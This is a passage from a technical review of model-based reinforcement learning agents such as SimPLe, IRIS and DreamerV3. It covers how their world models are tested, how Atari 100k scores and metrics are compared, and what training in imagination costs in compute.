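The most direct check is to run the same policy in the model and in the real environment, from matching starting points, and compare the returns. *Dream-MPC* (2026) does this for an agent that plans with its model. On a task that involves swinging up a two-part pendulum, the differences were small over three training runs with ten episodes each, so the agent was probably not exploiting its model. For agents like Dreamer, the comparison is best limited to rewards within the horizon, because a bad critic can look like a bad model if the critic's estimate is included.

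Testing several versions of the policy, including weak ones, can reveal model errors that a test of the best version alone could miss. *GroundedDream* (2026) compares success rates in three world models with those in a robot simulator. Two of the models overestimated success, most of all for weak policies, so good and bad policies looked more alike.

To keep the policy from affecting the comparison, a tester can replay recorded actions. The tester gives the model the first frames of a real episode that it was not trained on, then feeds it the recorded actions and compares its predictions with what happened, as Micheli and colleagues did for Pong. The step at which the predictions diverge from the episode suggests a sensible limit for the horizon. However, if the opening frames do not determine which opponents come next, the model may predict different ones and still be right. The test should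 also include recent episodes, because actions from an old policy seldom lead to the states that a newer one might exploit.

If an object disappears during the replay, encoding and decoding the real frame shows why. If the object is missing from the reconstruction, it was lost in encoding, and a better predictor will not bring it back. If the reconstruction is correct, the fault is in the prediction.

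Reward errors are worth counting separately, because a model can generate convincing frames and still miss the few events that earn reward. Kaiser and colleagues judged their models partly by how often the models correctly predicted the rewards in a sequence. For a game like Freeway, the first check is whether the recorded data contain any rewards.

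## Measuring sample efficiency and final performance

Sample efficiency is how well an agent plays after a small, fixed amount of real experience, and final performance is how well it plays once further experience hardly helps. An agent can do well on one measure and be mediocre on the other. Kaiser and colleagues trained SimPLe with budgets from 20,000 to 1 million steps. It did badly with 20,000 steps, but with 50,000 it did almost as well as with 100,000. In some games it scored as well after 100,000 steps as PPO did after 10 million. On average, though, PPO had caught up by 500,000 steps.

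### Scores on Atari 100k

The table gives human-normalised scores over the 26 games, where 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference. The interquartile mean, explained below, leaves out the best and worst runs. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Agent | Type | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Model-free | 0.11 | 0.02 | – |
| SPR (2021) | Model-free | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
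| MuZero | Search | 0.56 | 0.23 | – |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Search | 1.94 | 1.09 | – |
| SimPLe (2019) | Imagination | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| IRIS (2022) | Imagination | 1.05 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| TWM (2023) | Imagination | 0.96 | 0.51 | – |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Imagination | 1.25 | 0.49 | – |
| STORM (2023) | Imagination | 1.27 | 0.58 | – |
| DIAMOND (2024) | Imagination | 1.46 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| REM (2024) | Imagination | – | – | 0.67 |
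| HarmonyDream, a DreamerV3 variant | Imagination | 1.37 | 0.67 | – |
| OC-STORM, a STORM variant (2025) | Imagination | 1.35 | 0.44 | – |
| Simulus (2025) | Imagination | – | – | 0.99 |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | Imagination | 1.57 | 0.71 | – |

Micheli and colleagues report the figures for SPR, SimPLe, IRIS and the two search agents. Hafner and colleagues report those for PPO, TWM and DreamerV3. The remaining means and medians come from *DyMoDreamer*.

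Results have improved greatly since SimPLe by all of these measures, but DreamerV3 still beats the human reference in only 7 of the 26 games, compared with 10 for IRIS and 1 for SimPLe.

### How a few games decide the mean

Normalising a score divides it by the gap between human and random play, which varies widely between games. The gap is 12 points in Boxing and about 69,500 in Private Eye. In Boxing, DreamerV3 scored 82 and IRIS scored 70, so DreamerV3's 12-point lead is worth 1.0 on the normalised scale, the full gap between random and human play. In Private Eye, DreamerV3 scored 3,238 and IRIS scored 100, but this lead of 3,138 points is worth only 0.05.

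IRIS scored 84 points in Breakout, a normalised score of 2.85, while DreamerV3 scored 10, or 0.29. Without this game, DreamerV3's lead in mean normalised score would grow from 0.20 to 0.31. Boxing, Krull and Up N Down account for more than half of DreamerV3's mean. EfficientZero scored 414 in Breakout, a normalised score of 14.3, which accounts for 0.55 of its mean of 1.94.

The median avoids this problem but depends only on the two games in the middle of the ranking. An agent's scores in the twelve games below them could fall to zero without changing the median. The median can also jump when the score in a single game changes. IRIS scores 0.27 and 0.31 in its two middle games and 0.92 in the next one up. If it had reached human level in just one of its weak games, such as Alien, its median would have risen from 0.29 to 0.61.

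### The interquartile mean

In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues argued for the interquartile mean as a compromise between the mean and the median, and Micheli and colleagues followed their advice. The interquartile mean is the average of the pooled normalised scores from all runs in all games, after discarding the lowest and highest quarters. With five runs in each of 26 games, about 65 of the 130 scores remain. No single game can dominate the result, and it depends on many more scores than the median does.

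The choice of measure can change the ranking. IRIS beats SPR by the mean and by the interquartile mean, but SPR has the higher median. For DreamerV3 and IRIS, applying the calculation to the published average for each game gives 0.54 for both agents, although DreamerV3 leads clearly by the other two measures and scored higher in 19 of the 26 games. (IRIS's 0.50 in the table is based on individual runs.)

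The interquartile mean ignores the games an agent plays worst, so it isn't affected by DreamerV3's progress in Private Eye, from almost nothing to 5% of the human reference. The optimality gap does count such games. It is the average shortfall from the human score of 1, with any higher score counted as 1, so a lower gap is better. The gap is 0.73 for SimPLe, 0.58 for SPR and 0.51 for IRIS.

Agarwal and colleagues' other main concern was uncertainty. Many papers had reported single averages from a handful of runs, which could differ substantially from what an interval estimate would support. They recommend a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly draws runs at random within each game, recomputes the overall score and reports the range that covers 95% of the results. Researchers still use these tools. For example, *From Observations to Events* (2026) gives intervals for the mean, median, interquartile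 mean and optimality gap, and estimates the probability that its agent beats a rival on a randomly chosen game.

Results for single games show why intervals matter. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports that SPR averaged 180 in Bank Heist over five runs, with a 95% interval from 34 to 432. Micheli and colleagues report an average of 345 for the same agent over 100 runs. The two results are compatible, but someone comparing SPR with a new agent could reach opposite conclusions depending on which average they used.

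### Unequal test conditions

Agents with the same budget of 100,000 steps have often played under different conditions. Hafner and colleagues list the differences in an appendix to the DreamerV3 paper:

| Condition | Agents that use it |
|---|---|
| Information about lost lives | EfficientZero, SPR, IRIS, TWM |
| Early resets | EfficientZero, IRIS |
| Higher image resolution | EfficientZero, SPR |
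| A separate setting for one game | IRIS |
| Separate episodes for evaluation | SimPLe, EfficientZero, SPR, IRIS, TWM |

Information about lives helps because losing a life usually doesn't lower the score immediately. An agent that treats the loss as the end of an episode learns at once that no further reward follows. Without this signal, it must learn that losing a life shortens the game, and the evidence for that may come hundreds of steps later.

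Early resets send the agent back to the start before the game is over, which Hafner and colleagues say makes the data more varied. Without them, an agent with only two hours of play might spend much of it in one long episode. Higher resolution keeps small objects such as balls and bullets visible. Separate evaluation episodes measure the finished policy, whereas training scores include play by earlier, weaker versions and any exploration.

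IRIS uses a separate setting for Freeway, a low sampling temperature. This exception has little effect on its aggregate scores. If IRIS had scored 0 in Freeway, as DreamerV3 did, its mean would have been 1.01 instead of 1.05 and its median 0.27 instead of 0.29.

DreamerV3 uses none of these aids, so its lead over SPR and IRIS is probably larger than the difference in scores, and EfficientZero's lead over DreamerV3 is probably smaller. Nobody seems to have measured how much the aids affect these gaps, which would require running the same agent with and without them.

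Evaluations also differ in how they add randomness to the emulator. Like IRIS, REM, DIAMOND and Simulus, *Horizon Imagination* (2026) leaves out sticky actions and instead begins each episode with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing. This varies only the starting position, whereas sticky actions add randomness throughout the episode. After a random start the game is deterministic, so a policy can rely on exact timing.

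The reference scores need checking too. As is usual, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) takes its random and human scores from an older paper by Mnih and colleagues instead of measuring them again, but Hafner and colleagues note that these values vary across the literature. Some scores also use a different scale. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) reports a median of 0.77 on the 26 games, which is not directly comparable with DyMoDreamer's 0.71 because a score of 1 in Kim's paper stands for an expert PPO policy trained on hundreds of millions of interactions. The same policy collected the data for the world model, so the result is good evidence of the model's accuracy but doesn't measure how well an agent learns from its own two hours of play.

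Comparing an agent with a modified version of itself avoids most of these problems, so a small gain in such a test is better evidence for a design than a large gap between unrelated agents. *From Observations to Events* adds the same event-based component to DreamerV3 and to Simulus and compares each new agent with its original. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) keeps Simulus's Atari settings and adds only two of its own. *JEDI* (2026), which develops a latent version of DIAMOND, follows IRIS's evaluation code.

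### Whether imagination is what saves data

Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with Rainbow, a model-free agent. Rainbow needed at least twice as many steps to match SimPLe in more than half of the games, and over ten times as many in Freeway. This appeared to show that practice in a learned model reduces the real experience an agent needs, but they had tuned Rainbow for a budget of 1 million steps, ten times what SimPLe received.

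van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, argued that the result should be surprising. Rainbow has a replay buffer, and a buffer is itself a kind of model: asked what followed a recorded state and action, it gives the true answer. If a learned model were perfect and the agent used it only to reproduce recorded transitions, training on its output would be identical to training on the buffer. A learned model makes mistakes, so used in this way it should do no better, and it costs more to run.

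They tested the argument by giving Rainbow more practice on the same data. Three settings changed:

- Rainbow drew a batch of 32 recorded transitions after every step instead of every fourth step.
- It began learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000.
- Its value estimates added up 20 real rewards before turning to the network's own prediction, instead of 3.

The retuned agent matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was roughly 25% ahead by 100,000. It scored higher in 17 of the 26 games. It trained on 3.2 million replayed transitions, while SimPLe used 15.2 million imagined ones.

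Kaiser and colleagues replied that this comparison used the results in their first preprint, which they later improved. Against the improved SimPLe, the retuned Rainbow was better in 13 games and worse in 13. This tie still removes the original evidence that learning in imagination saves data. Much of SimPLe's apparent advantage came from training more on each real step, which a model-free agent can also do.

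Van Hasselt and colleagues also showed that mixing recorded states with a model's predictions can make learning unstable. In their smallest example there are two states, numbered 1 and 2, and no rewards, so both true values are 0. The critic has a single weight w and estimates the value of state s as w × s. Whatever the current state, the next one is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so with γ = 0.99 the training target is always

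0.99 × (w + 2w) / 2 = 1.485w

Suppose w is positive. In state 1 the estimate is w, which is below the target, so the update raises w. In state 2 the estimate is 2w, which is above the target, so the update lowers w. If training picks state 1 with probability d, the average change in w is proportional to

d × (1.485 − 1)w + (1 − d) × 2 × (1.485 − 2)w

For d above about 0.68 this is positive, and w grows without limit even though every prediction of the next state is correct. This happens because the model often leads to state 2, but training seldom corrects the estimate there. Uniform replay of whole recorded episodes cannot diverge in this way, at least with a linear critic like this one, because it updates the same states it moves to.

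Their suggested remedies are to keep running the model and train on the states it generates, and to rely less on the critic by using returns over several steps. Dreamer and IRIS do both, with rollouts of 15 or 20 steps and lambda-returns. The first remedy is limited by the model's accuracy because prediction errors compound over a rollout.

The equivalence argument made by van Hasselt and colleagues also applies less to these agents. The agents' rollouts follow the current policy's choices, which can include actions that were never taken in the real environment, and a replay buffer has no recorded outcomes for those. Van Hasselt and colleagues accept that a model can generalise in this way, but they expected this to be more useful for choosing actions by search, where a wrong prediction does not enter the training data as if it were real experience.

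### Model-free and search-based rivals

Later model-free agents did much better than the retuned Rainbow. SPR, which uses no imagined rollouts, has a mean of 0.62 and a median of 0.40, two to three times SimPLe's. IRIS, which learns in imagination, then scored higher than SPR on the mean and interquartile mean. Micheli and colleagues point out that SPR and similar agents relied on extra techniques, such as altered copies of images and replaying some experiences more often than others. DreamerV3's advantage is clearer, because it scored higher than SPR in 22 of the 26 games without life information or higher resolution.

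However, SPR is no longer the strongest model-free competitor. BBF (2023) gets its data efficiency mainly from a deeper and wider network, which Kim says helped more than complicated changes to the algorithm. *NASDAQ* describes a 2026 agent based on Q-learning that beat DreamerV3 in some games, including Asterix (1,320 points to 1,062) and Breakout (17 to 10). It did far worse in others, scoring 35 in Bank Heist against DreamerV3's 398 and 4,880 in Battle Zone against 20,300. These mixed results make it hard to attribute an advantage to imagination itself.

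EfficientZero, which uses its model for search rather than imagined practice, poses a harder challenge to supporters of learning in imagination. Breakout accounts for much of its mean score, but it also has a median of 1.09 and beat the human reference in 14 games. It scored 25,558 in Asterix, while no other agent that Micheli and colleagues list reached 2,000.

Hafner and colleagues reply that early resets make the comparison difficult, and that EfficientZero also needs tree search, prioritised replay and a schedule for its settings. Like the IRIS paper's objections to search, these are reasons to prefer a simpler agent, but they don't explain the difference in scores. EfficientZero's scores are averaged over only three runs per game, but the gap in the median is too large to dismiss for that reason.

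The results suggest that an agent can get by with less real experience by learning more from each step, and that imagination is one good way to do this. Other ways are replay, better representations, larger networks and search. No comparison on Atari 100k switches only imagination on or off while keeping the network, amount of training and test conditions the same.

### Atari with 200 million frames

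The older Atari benchmark has 57 games and a budget of 200 million frames. The DreamerV2 paper reported that DreamerV2 outperformed the model-free agents Rainbow and IQN at this budget. Hafner and colleagues, who used sticky actions, report that DreamerV3 outperforms Rainbow, IQN and MuZero.

| Measure over the games | PPO | MuZero | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, human reference = 1 | 1.80 | 6.93 | 8.30 |
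| Mean, human reference = 1 | 8.92 | 30.54 | 33.81 |
| Mean, human record = 1 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Mean, human record = 1, each game capped at 1 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The human reference is too low to be informative here, since the record holders' mean on that scale is about 1,230. The last row is the most useful, and shows DreamerV3 slightly ahead of MuZero and both agents far from the best human play in a typical game. An earlier version of DreamerV2 scored 0.25 by the same measure in its ablation study, on 55 games.

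DreamerV3's overall lead was small, but it scored far above MuZero in some games and far below it in others. It scored 802,698 in Chopper Command, where MuZero scored 8,945, and 26,432 in Private Eye, where MuZero scored 100. MuZero scored five times as much as DreamerV3 in Alien and twice as much in Breakout. In Skiing, DreamerV3, MuZero and PPO all scored close to −30,000, well below random play at −17,098. PPO scored highest in Montezuma's Revenge, with 2,368 points to DreamerV3's 1,852 and MuZero's 0.

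The two budgets also show which of DreamerV3's weaknesses at 100,000 steps disappear with more experience:

| Game | DreamerV3, 400,000 frames | DreamerV3, 200 million frames | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 34 | 30 |
| Pong | −4 | 20 | 15 |
| Breakout | 10 | 384 | 30 |
| Alien | 1,118 | 10,977 | 7,128 |
| Seaquest | 962 | 356,584 | 42,055 |
| Private Eye | 3,238 | 26,432 | 69,571 |

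With 500 times the data used in Atari 100k, the agent that never scored in Freeway and lost at Pong plays both well. Its architecture can evidently represent these games, as well as the small ball in Breakout, so its low scores on Atari 100k reflect slow learning or poor exploration. Its score in Private Eye remains far below human level even with the additional data.

### Other domains

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 with the same learning settings on several other benchmarks, changing only the model size and the amount of training per step. The table gives average scores, each on its benchmark's own scale, beside the best rival in their comparison with the same amount of data:

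| Benchmark | Budget | DreamerV3 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMLab, 30 three-dimensional tasks | 100 million frames | 71.4 | PPO, 35.9 |
| ProcGen, 16 games with randomised levels | 50 million steps | 66.0 | PPG, 64.9 |
| Control from sensor readings, 18 tasks | 500,000 steps | 754 | D4PG, 733 |
| Control from images, 20 tasks | 1 million steps | 786 | DrQ-v2, 705 |
| BSuite, 23 small diagnostic tests | Varies | 66 | Boot DQN, 60 |

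Adding up the scores in the DreamerV3 paper shows that it swaps the mean and median labels for the two control benchmarks. The 861 quoted above as DreamerV3's mean, in the comparison with MuDreamer, is therefore its median. Its true mean is 786, practically equal to MuDreamer's 785.

DMLab gives the strongest evidence of sample efficiency. IMPALA, a model-free agent designed for training at large scale, scored 31.0 with 100 million frames, the same number DreamerV3 used. With a billion frames it scored 66.3, still below DreamerV3. With 10 billion, IMPALA reached 85.1 and another model-free agent, R2D2+, reached 85.4. These results don't show that the model-free agents can reach higher scores than DreamerV3, because Hafner and colleagues lacked the resources to train DreamerV3 for that long. DreamerV3 also scored 40.1 on a visual search task where PPO scored 76.6, and it earned almost no reward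 in one-on-one laser tag.

On ProcGen, DreamerV3 effectively tied with PPG, a descendant of PPO tuned for the benchmark. DreamerV3 scored higher in 9 of the 16 games, with only one run per game. It scored 23.8 to PPG's 13.4 in Plunder, but 8.6 to PPG's 31.3 in Bigfish. It also did worse than ordinary PPO in Bigfish and Miner.

DreamerV3's lead over D4PG in control from sensor readings depends on one task. In Finger Turn Hard, where a simulated finger must rotate an object to a target, DreamerV3 scored 889 and D4PG 421. Without that task, D4PG would be slightly ahead, by 752 to 746. DreamerV3's lead in control from images is more solid, though DrQ-v2 did better at spinning an object with a finger (862 to 589). Neither comparison includes TD-MPC2, the planning agent that beats DreamerV3 on continuous control.

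BSuite scores an agent's abilities separately, and DreamerV3 did poorly on exploration, scoring 0.01 to Boot DQN's 0.68. In Deep Sea, an agent reaches the reward only by following one long sequence of actions, which it is very unlikely to find at random. Freeway poses the same difficulty when the budget is small. Boot DQN, which is built to explore systematically, solved Deep Sea completely, while DreamerV3 scored 0. DreamerV3 did best of all the agents on memory and on handling rewards of different sizes, the problem that its symlog and twohot techniques address.

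### Craftax

Some recent work has moved to Craftax-classic, a version of the survival game Crafter. The player explores an open two-dimensional world, gathers materials, makes tools and fights off enemies, earning rewards for new achievements. The game tests exploration and long-term planning more than most Atari games do. Researchers usually limit training to 1 million steps.

*Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu et al., 2025) reports an agent that reached 69.7% of the maximum reward within this budget. The paper gives 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for human players, so its agent is the first to pass the human score on this benchmark. The DreamerV3 figure equals 11.7 of the game's 22 achievements, the same total reward that Hauri and Zenke list for it in the original Crafter. The figure therefore probably comes from the older version of the game, which would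 make the comparison a little less direct than it looks.

Dedieu and colleagues first built a strong model-free agent, whose policy combines convolutional and recurrent layers, and then added a Transformer world model. Part of the lead over DreamerV3 may therefore come from the better policy network, as with the retuned Rainbow on Atari.

Craftax's graphics may also suit token-based models unusually well. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, which tests its agent on Craftax-classic and Atari, divides each 63 × 63 frame into 81 tokens, enough for one per 7 × 7 block of pixels. Because the Craftax world is made of square tiles, a token can stand for a tree, a stone or an enemy. Objects in Atari games move a few pixels at a time and don't line up with a grid, so a model that excels at Craftax may lose some of its advantage on Atari.

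## Compute: what each agent costs and what more compute buys

An agent that learns in imagination uses more computation so that it needs less real experience. The amount of computation varies widely between agents. Training SimPLe on one Atari 100k game took about fifty times as much as training DreamerV3.

### Training time for one game

Hafner and colleagues converted several agents' training times into GPU-days on an Nvidia A100. One GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day. The middle column gives the hardware and training times behind the figures, mostly as Micheli and colleagues report them.

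| Agent | Original hardware and time | A100 GPU-days per game |
|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 3 weeks on one P100 | 5.0 |
| IRIS | 7 days on one A100, shared by two games | 3.5 |
| EfficientZero | 7 hours on four RTX 3090s | 0.6 |
| TWM | – | 0.4 |
| DreamerV3 | One A100 | 0.1 |
| SPR | 4.6 hours on one P100 | 0.1 |

The conversion assumes that an A100 is twice as fast as a V100, the model before it, and that a V100 is twice as fast as the older P100. Real ratios depend on the network and the program, so the figures are rough. EfficientZero's 28 GPU-hours convert to 0.6 days only if an RTX 3090, a gaming card, counts as a V100. By the same rule, SPR's 4.6 hours would be 0.05 days, half the listed figure. Rounding also matters at the bottom of the table, where 0.1 can mean anything from 0.05 to 0.15.

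GPU-days don't measure everything an agent needs to run. EfficientZero runs many CPU threads in parallel and has a tree search written in a faster programming language, while IRIS and SPR need only one GPU and one CPU. GPU-days also differ from elapsed time. EfficientZero finished training on a game in 7 hours because it used four GPUs, while a pair of IRIS runs took a week.

SimPLe and IRIS use several times as much compute as the other agents. DreamerV3 uses about as much as SPR, which trains no policy in imagination, so learning in imagination does not in itself require a lot of compute. Some later agents, such as STORM and R2-Dreamer, train faster still.

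Long training times also limit what researchers can find out. Five runs on each of the 26 games make 130 runs, which would take about 13 A100-days for DreamerV3, 455 for IRIS and 650 for SimPLe. On the P100s of its time, SimPLe would have taken more than seven GPU-years. Kaiser and colleagues got their best overall results by training the world model five times as long, but used the shorter training in their other ablations because the longer training required too much compute.

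With that fivefold increase, the average score rose from 5 to 13 in Pong and from 763 to 1,480 in Ms. Pac-Man, but fell from 4,540 to 2,205 in Krull and from 323 to 51 in Kangaroo. Each game had five runs, and scores varied widely between them, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

### Where SimPLe's three weeks went

At 32 milliseconds each on a P100, SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined steps per game take

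15,200,000 × 0.032 seconds = 486,400 seconds, or about 5.6 days

The real emulator needs 0.4 milliseconds per step, so it could produce the same number of steps in about 1.7 hours.

Training the world model takes additional time. SimPLe's schedule adds up to 45,000 + 14 × 15,000 = 255,000 updates. Kaiser and colleagues measured 0.7 seconds for backpropagation on a batch of two examples. If every update took that long, training the model would add 2.1 days. If the schedule describes the shorter training, the fivefold version would add about 10 days instead, bringing the total to about 16 days. Training the policy could account for much of the remaining time.

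This is a poor trade for Atari, because the emulator can generate real steps with very little compute. The comparison changes when the environment can't run faster than real time. An Atari agent in normal play makes 15 decisions a second, so 15.2 million real steps would take 11.7 days without a break. SimPLe's slow simulator would produce that many steps in about half the time, although training the model would take up much or all of the time saved.

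A learned simulator is therefore worth using when real steps are slow, scarce or risky. A robot, for example, wears out and needs someone to pick it up when it falls. Micheli and colleagues note that an agent may also injure people or damage its surroundings while it trains, and they expect learning in imagination to reduce that risk greatly. Some risk remains because agents like IRIS still have to collect data in the real environment.

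Learned simulators have also become faster since SimPLe, and no longer have to be slower than the emulators they imitate. DreamerV3 predicts compact codes instead of images and runs about a thousand rollouts in parallel. It imagines up to 192 million steps per game (calculated below) in 0.1 days, or roughly 20,000 steps a second, including all training time. A single emulator produces 2,500 real steps a second, but many can run in parallel, so the real game may still need less compute.

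### The replay ratio

The replay ratio is the number of recorded time steps an agent trains on for each time step it collects. A ratio of 1 means the agent uses each step once on average. DreamerV3's ratio on Atari 100k is 128.

To find how often the agent updates its networks, divide the ratio by the number of steps in a batch. DreamerV3's batches have 16 sequences of 64 steps, and each step in Atari lasts four frames:

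128 / (16 × 64 × 4) = 1/32

DreamerV3 therefore makes one gradient step for every 32 frames, or every 8 decisions. Over 400,000 frames, it makes 12,500.

IRIS makes far more updates. It runs for 600 rounds, and each component gets 200 updates per round after its starting delay. This gives 595 × 200 = 119,000 updates for the autoencoder, 115,000 for the Transformer, and 110,000 for the actor and critic. Comparing update counts alone is misleading, though, because the batches differ in size. An autoencoder batch has 256 frames, a Transformer batch has 64 sequences of 20 steps (1,280 steps in total), and the actor and critic train on 64 rollouts of up to 20 steps.

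Multiplying updates by batch size gives a fairer comparison:

| Quantity per game | IRIS | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per component | 110,000–119,000 | 12,500 |
| Recorded steps used to train the dynamics network | 147 million | 12.8 million |
| The same, per step collected | 1,472 | 128 |
| Imagined steps for the policy | Up to 141 million | Up to 192 million |

DreamerV3 makes about a ninth as many updates as IRIS but gives its policy more imagined practice, because each update starts a rollout from each of the 1,024 recorded steps in the batch. IRIS takes about 35 times as long to train because it trains its dynamics network on more than eleven times as many recorded steps as DreamerV3 and generates 16 tokens for every imagined frame.

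Nobody has shown that IRIS needs so many updates. A Transformer that has to learn a vocabulary of image tokens may need more training than DreamerV3's recurrent network, but the IRIS paper does not compare different numbers of updates for the same amount of real experience.

The replay ratio also explains why DreamerV3's training time varies so much between benchmarks. An early version of the DreamerV3 paper lists each benchmark's replay ratio and training time on a V100. The last two columns are calculated from those figures and the batch size. The Atari 100k agent had 18 million parameters, and the others had 200 million.

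| Benchmark | Agent steps | Replay ratio | GPU-days | Updates | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | 100,000 | 1,024 | 0.5 | 100,000 | 0.43 |
| Crafter | 1 million | 512 | 2 | 500,000 | 0.35 |
| DMLab | 12.5 million | 64 | 4 | 780,000 | 0.44 |
| Atari, 200 million frames | 50 million | 64 | 16 | 3.1 million | 0.44 |
| Minecraft | 100 million | 16 | 17 | 1.6 million | 0.94 |

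Hafner and colleagues used high training ratios where real steps were few and low ones where they were plentiful. The full Atari benchmark has 500 times as many steps as Atari 100k but took only 32 times as long, because each step led to a sixteenth as much training. An update took about the same time in four of the five rows, so total training time depended mainly on the number of updates. Minecraft took about twice as long per update, probably because the agent had to play 64 steps of a slower game for each one.

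The small network was no faster per update than the large ones. The times are rounded, but they suggest that a small network leaves part of the graphics processor idle because the imagined steps run one after another. Shrinking such a network may save little time.

### Larger models and more updates

Hafner and colleagues tested how more compute affects DreamerV3 by training models with 12 million to 400 million parameters on Crafter and one DMLab task. They also varied the replay ratio, and kept the other settings fixed. Larger models scored higher and needed fewer real steps to do so. Higher replay ratios also reduced the amount of real experience the agent needed.

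Using a larger model or a higher replay ratio improves data efficiency without retuning the agent, which is useful when real steps are slow or expensive to collect. Doubling the ratio doubles the number of updates, so the extra compute is easy to predict. In the *Nature* version, Hafner and colleagues describe larger models as a predictable way to improve both scores and data efficiency. Two tasks are limited evidence for that claim, although the consistent trend across model sizes makes a lucky result unlikely. The tests also don't show where the improvement stops, though further training on the same recordings must eventually stop teaching the agent anything new.

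DreamerV3's early and later Atari 100k results hint at a trade-off between model size and the number of updates. The early version used a model with 18 million parameters and a training ratio of 1,024. The later version uses 200 million parameters and a training ratio of 128, so it is about eleven times as large and makes an eighth as many updates.

| Atari 100k | 18 million parameters, 100,000 updates | 200 million parameters, 12,500 updates |
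|---|---|---|
| Mean human-normalised score | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Median human-normalised score | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Pong | 18 | −4 |
| Breakout | 31 | 10 |
| Battle Zone | 12,250 | 20,300 |
| Private Eye | 882 | 3,238 |

The later agent scored slightly higher on average, but it lost at Pong, which the earlier one had nearly mastered. Pong and Breakout both depend on hitting a small ball with exact timing, which perhaps takes many updates to learn. Hafner and colleagues also changed other parts of the agent between versions, so the comparison can't show whether this explanation is right. Someone who finds DreamerV3 weak at such a game could raise the replay ratio before looking for a different world model.

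### A hundred times as much data for IRIS

Micheli and colleagues gave IRIS 10 million real steps per game instead of 100,000. They cut updates from one per real step to one per 50 to keep the training time manageable.

| Measure over 26 games | 100,000 steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean human-normalised score | 1.046 | 7.488 |
| Median | 0.289 | 1.207 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.501 | 2.239 |
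| Optimality gap | 0.512 | 0.282 |
| Games above the human reference | 10 | 15 |

At one update per 50 steps, IRIS makes 200,000 updates over 10 million steps, less than twice as many as in the original experiment. So the improvement came with a hundred times as much data but only modestly more training. IRIS's low scores on Atari 100k are evidently due in large part to having little experience from a narrow range of situations, and more training on the same data might not have helped nearly as much as adding new data.

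The mean exaggerates the gain because two games, Demon Attack and Gopher, account for half of the new mean. Demon Attack's score rose from 2,034 to 96,219 and Gopher's from 2,236 to 97,371. The median and interquartile mean still more than quadrupled, so the improvement was broad.

Additional experience hardly changed the scores in some games. Private Eye stayed at 100 points, Ms. Pac-Man rose from 999 to 1,233, and Amidar rose from 143 to 213, against a human reference of 1,720. Micheli and colleagues blame hard exploration and visual details that 16 tokens can't capture, and more data of the same kind solves neither problem. Bank Heist was an exception. Additional experience raised its score from 53 to 922 with 16 tokens, while using 64 tokens with the small budget raised it only to 282.

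### When a larger world model is worse

Kim tested Transformer world models of different sizes on the 26 games of Atari 100k and found that whether a larger model is better depends on the game. DreamerV3's results, by contrast, suggest that a larger model is always better. Kim ran the study because IRIS, TWM, STORM and their successors differ in depth, width and memory length as well as in design, so part of a new agent's advantage may come from its size.

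To isolate the effect of model size, Kim kept the data and the design fixed. The expert PPO policy played 100,000 steps in each game, and the world model learned only from recordings of that play. This removes the feedback loop in which a better policy collects better data. Expert play also reaches the later stages of games such as Hero, Frostbite and Q*bert, which random play would miss.

The world model is deliberately plain:

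- A variational autoencoder compresses each frame into a vector of continuous numbers. One autoencoder serves all the games.
- A Transformer of the GPT type reads a sequence of codes, actions and rewards. It predicts the next code with a squared-error loss.
- It predicts the reward by classification. Kim keeps only the reward's sign (negative, zero or positive) and combines it with whether the episode ends, which makes six classes.
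- PPO trains the policy inside the model, with the same network settings and number of steps as the expert. If the policy falls short of the expert, the world model is the likely reason.

Kim first trained a separate world model for each game. Larger models predicted better in some games and worse in others, even though the amount of data and the range of model sizes were the same for every game.

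The explanation uses the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can fit its training data almost perfectly. Below the threshold, the classical rule of statistics applies. A model that is too small misses real patterns, and one that is too large starts to fit chance details of the recordings, so its predictions for new situations get worse. Past the threshold, predictions can improve again, because many models fit the training data equally well and training tends to find relatively smooth ones. Kim's results suggest that 100,000 steps are enough to reach this second regime in some games but not in others.

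Next, Kim trained a single Transformer on 2.6 million steps from all 26 games. Past the threshold, making this model larger improved its predictions in every game, including those where enlarging a single-game model had made predictions worse. One possible reason is that a model trained on 26 games can't use all its spare capacity to memorise chance details of one.

Better predictions also led to better policies. The median score of 0.77 reported above means that in half of the games, a policy trained only in imagination recovered at least about three-quarters of the expert's advantage over random play. The world model was given only 100,000 recorded steps of each game. Training the policy still took a lot of compute, because it practised for hundreds of millions of imagined steps, as many as the expert had taken in the real game.

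Kim's findings and those of Hafner and colleagues can both be true. DreamerV3 collects its own data, and the tasks in its scaling test allowed at least ten times as many real steps as Atari 100k. Its world model also differs in using random codes and a loss that discourages unpredictable detail, which may protect it from fitting chance patterns in the data. For a single environment with little data, it is safer to try several model sizes than to assume that the largest will perform best. If recordings from related environments are available, training one model on all of them may make a large model worthwhile.

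The study does not show whether joint training would help an agent that learns from scratch, whose early recordings come from poor play in every game.

### Cheaper rollouts for diffusion models

Denoising makes rollouts slow in diffusion world models. DIAMOND finishes one frame before it starts the next, so all the denoising passes in a rollout have to run one after another. *Horizon Imagination* shortens this sequence by denoising several future frames at once, starting on later frames before earlier ones are finished. Each pass removes a little noise from all of them, and the nearest frame is the clearest.

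The policy has to choose an action from a frame that is still partly noise, and the next frame depends on that action. As the frame clears, the policy might choose a different action, and the later frames would then follow from an action the agent no longer takes. *Horizon Imagination* adds a stabilisation mechanism to address this problem. The method works with policies that sample from a fixed set of actions, as in Atari.

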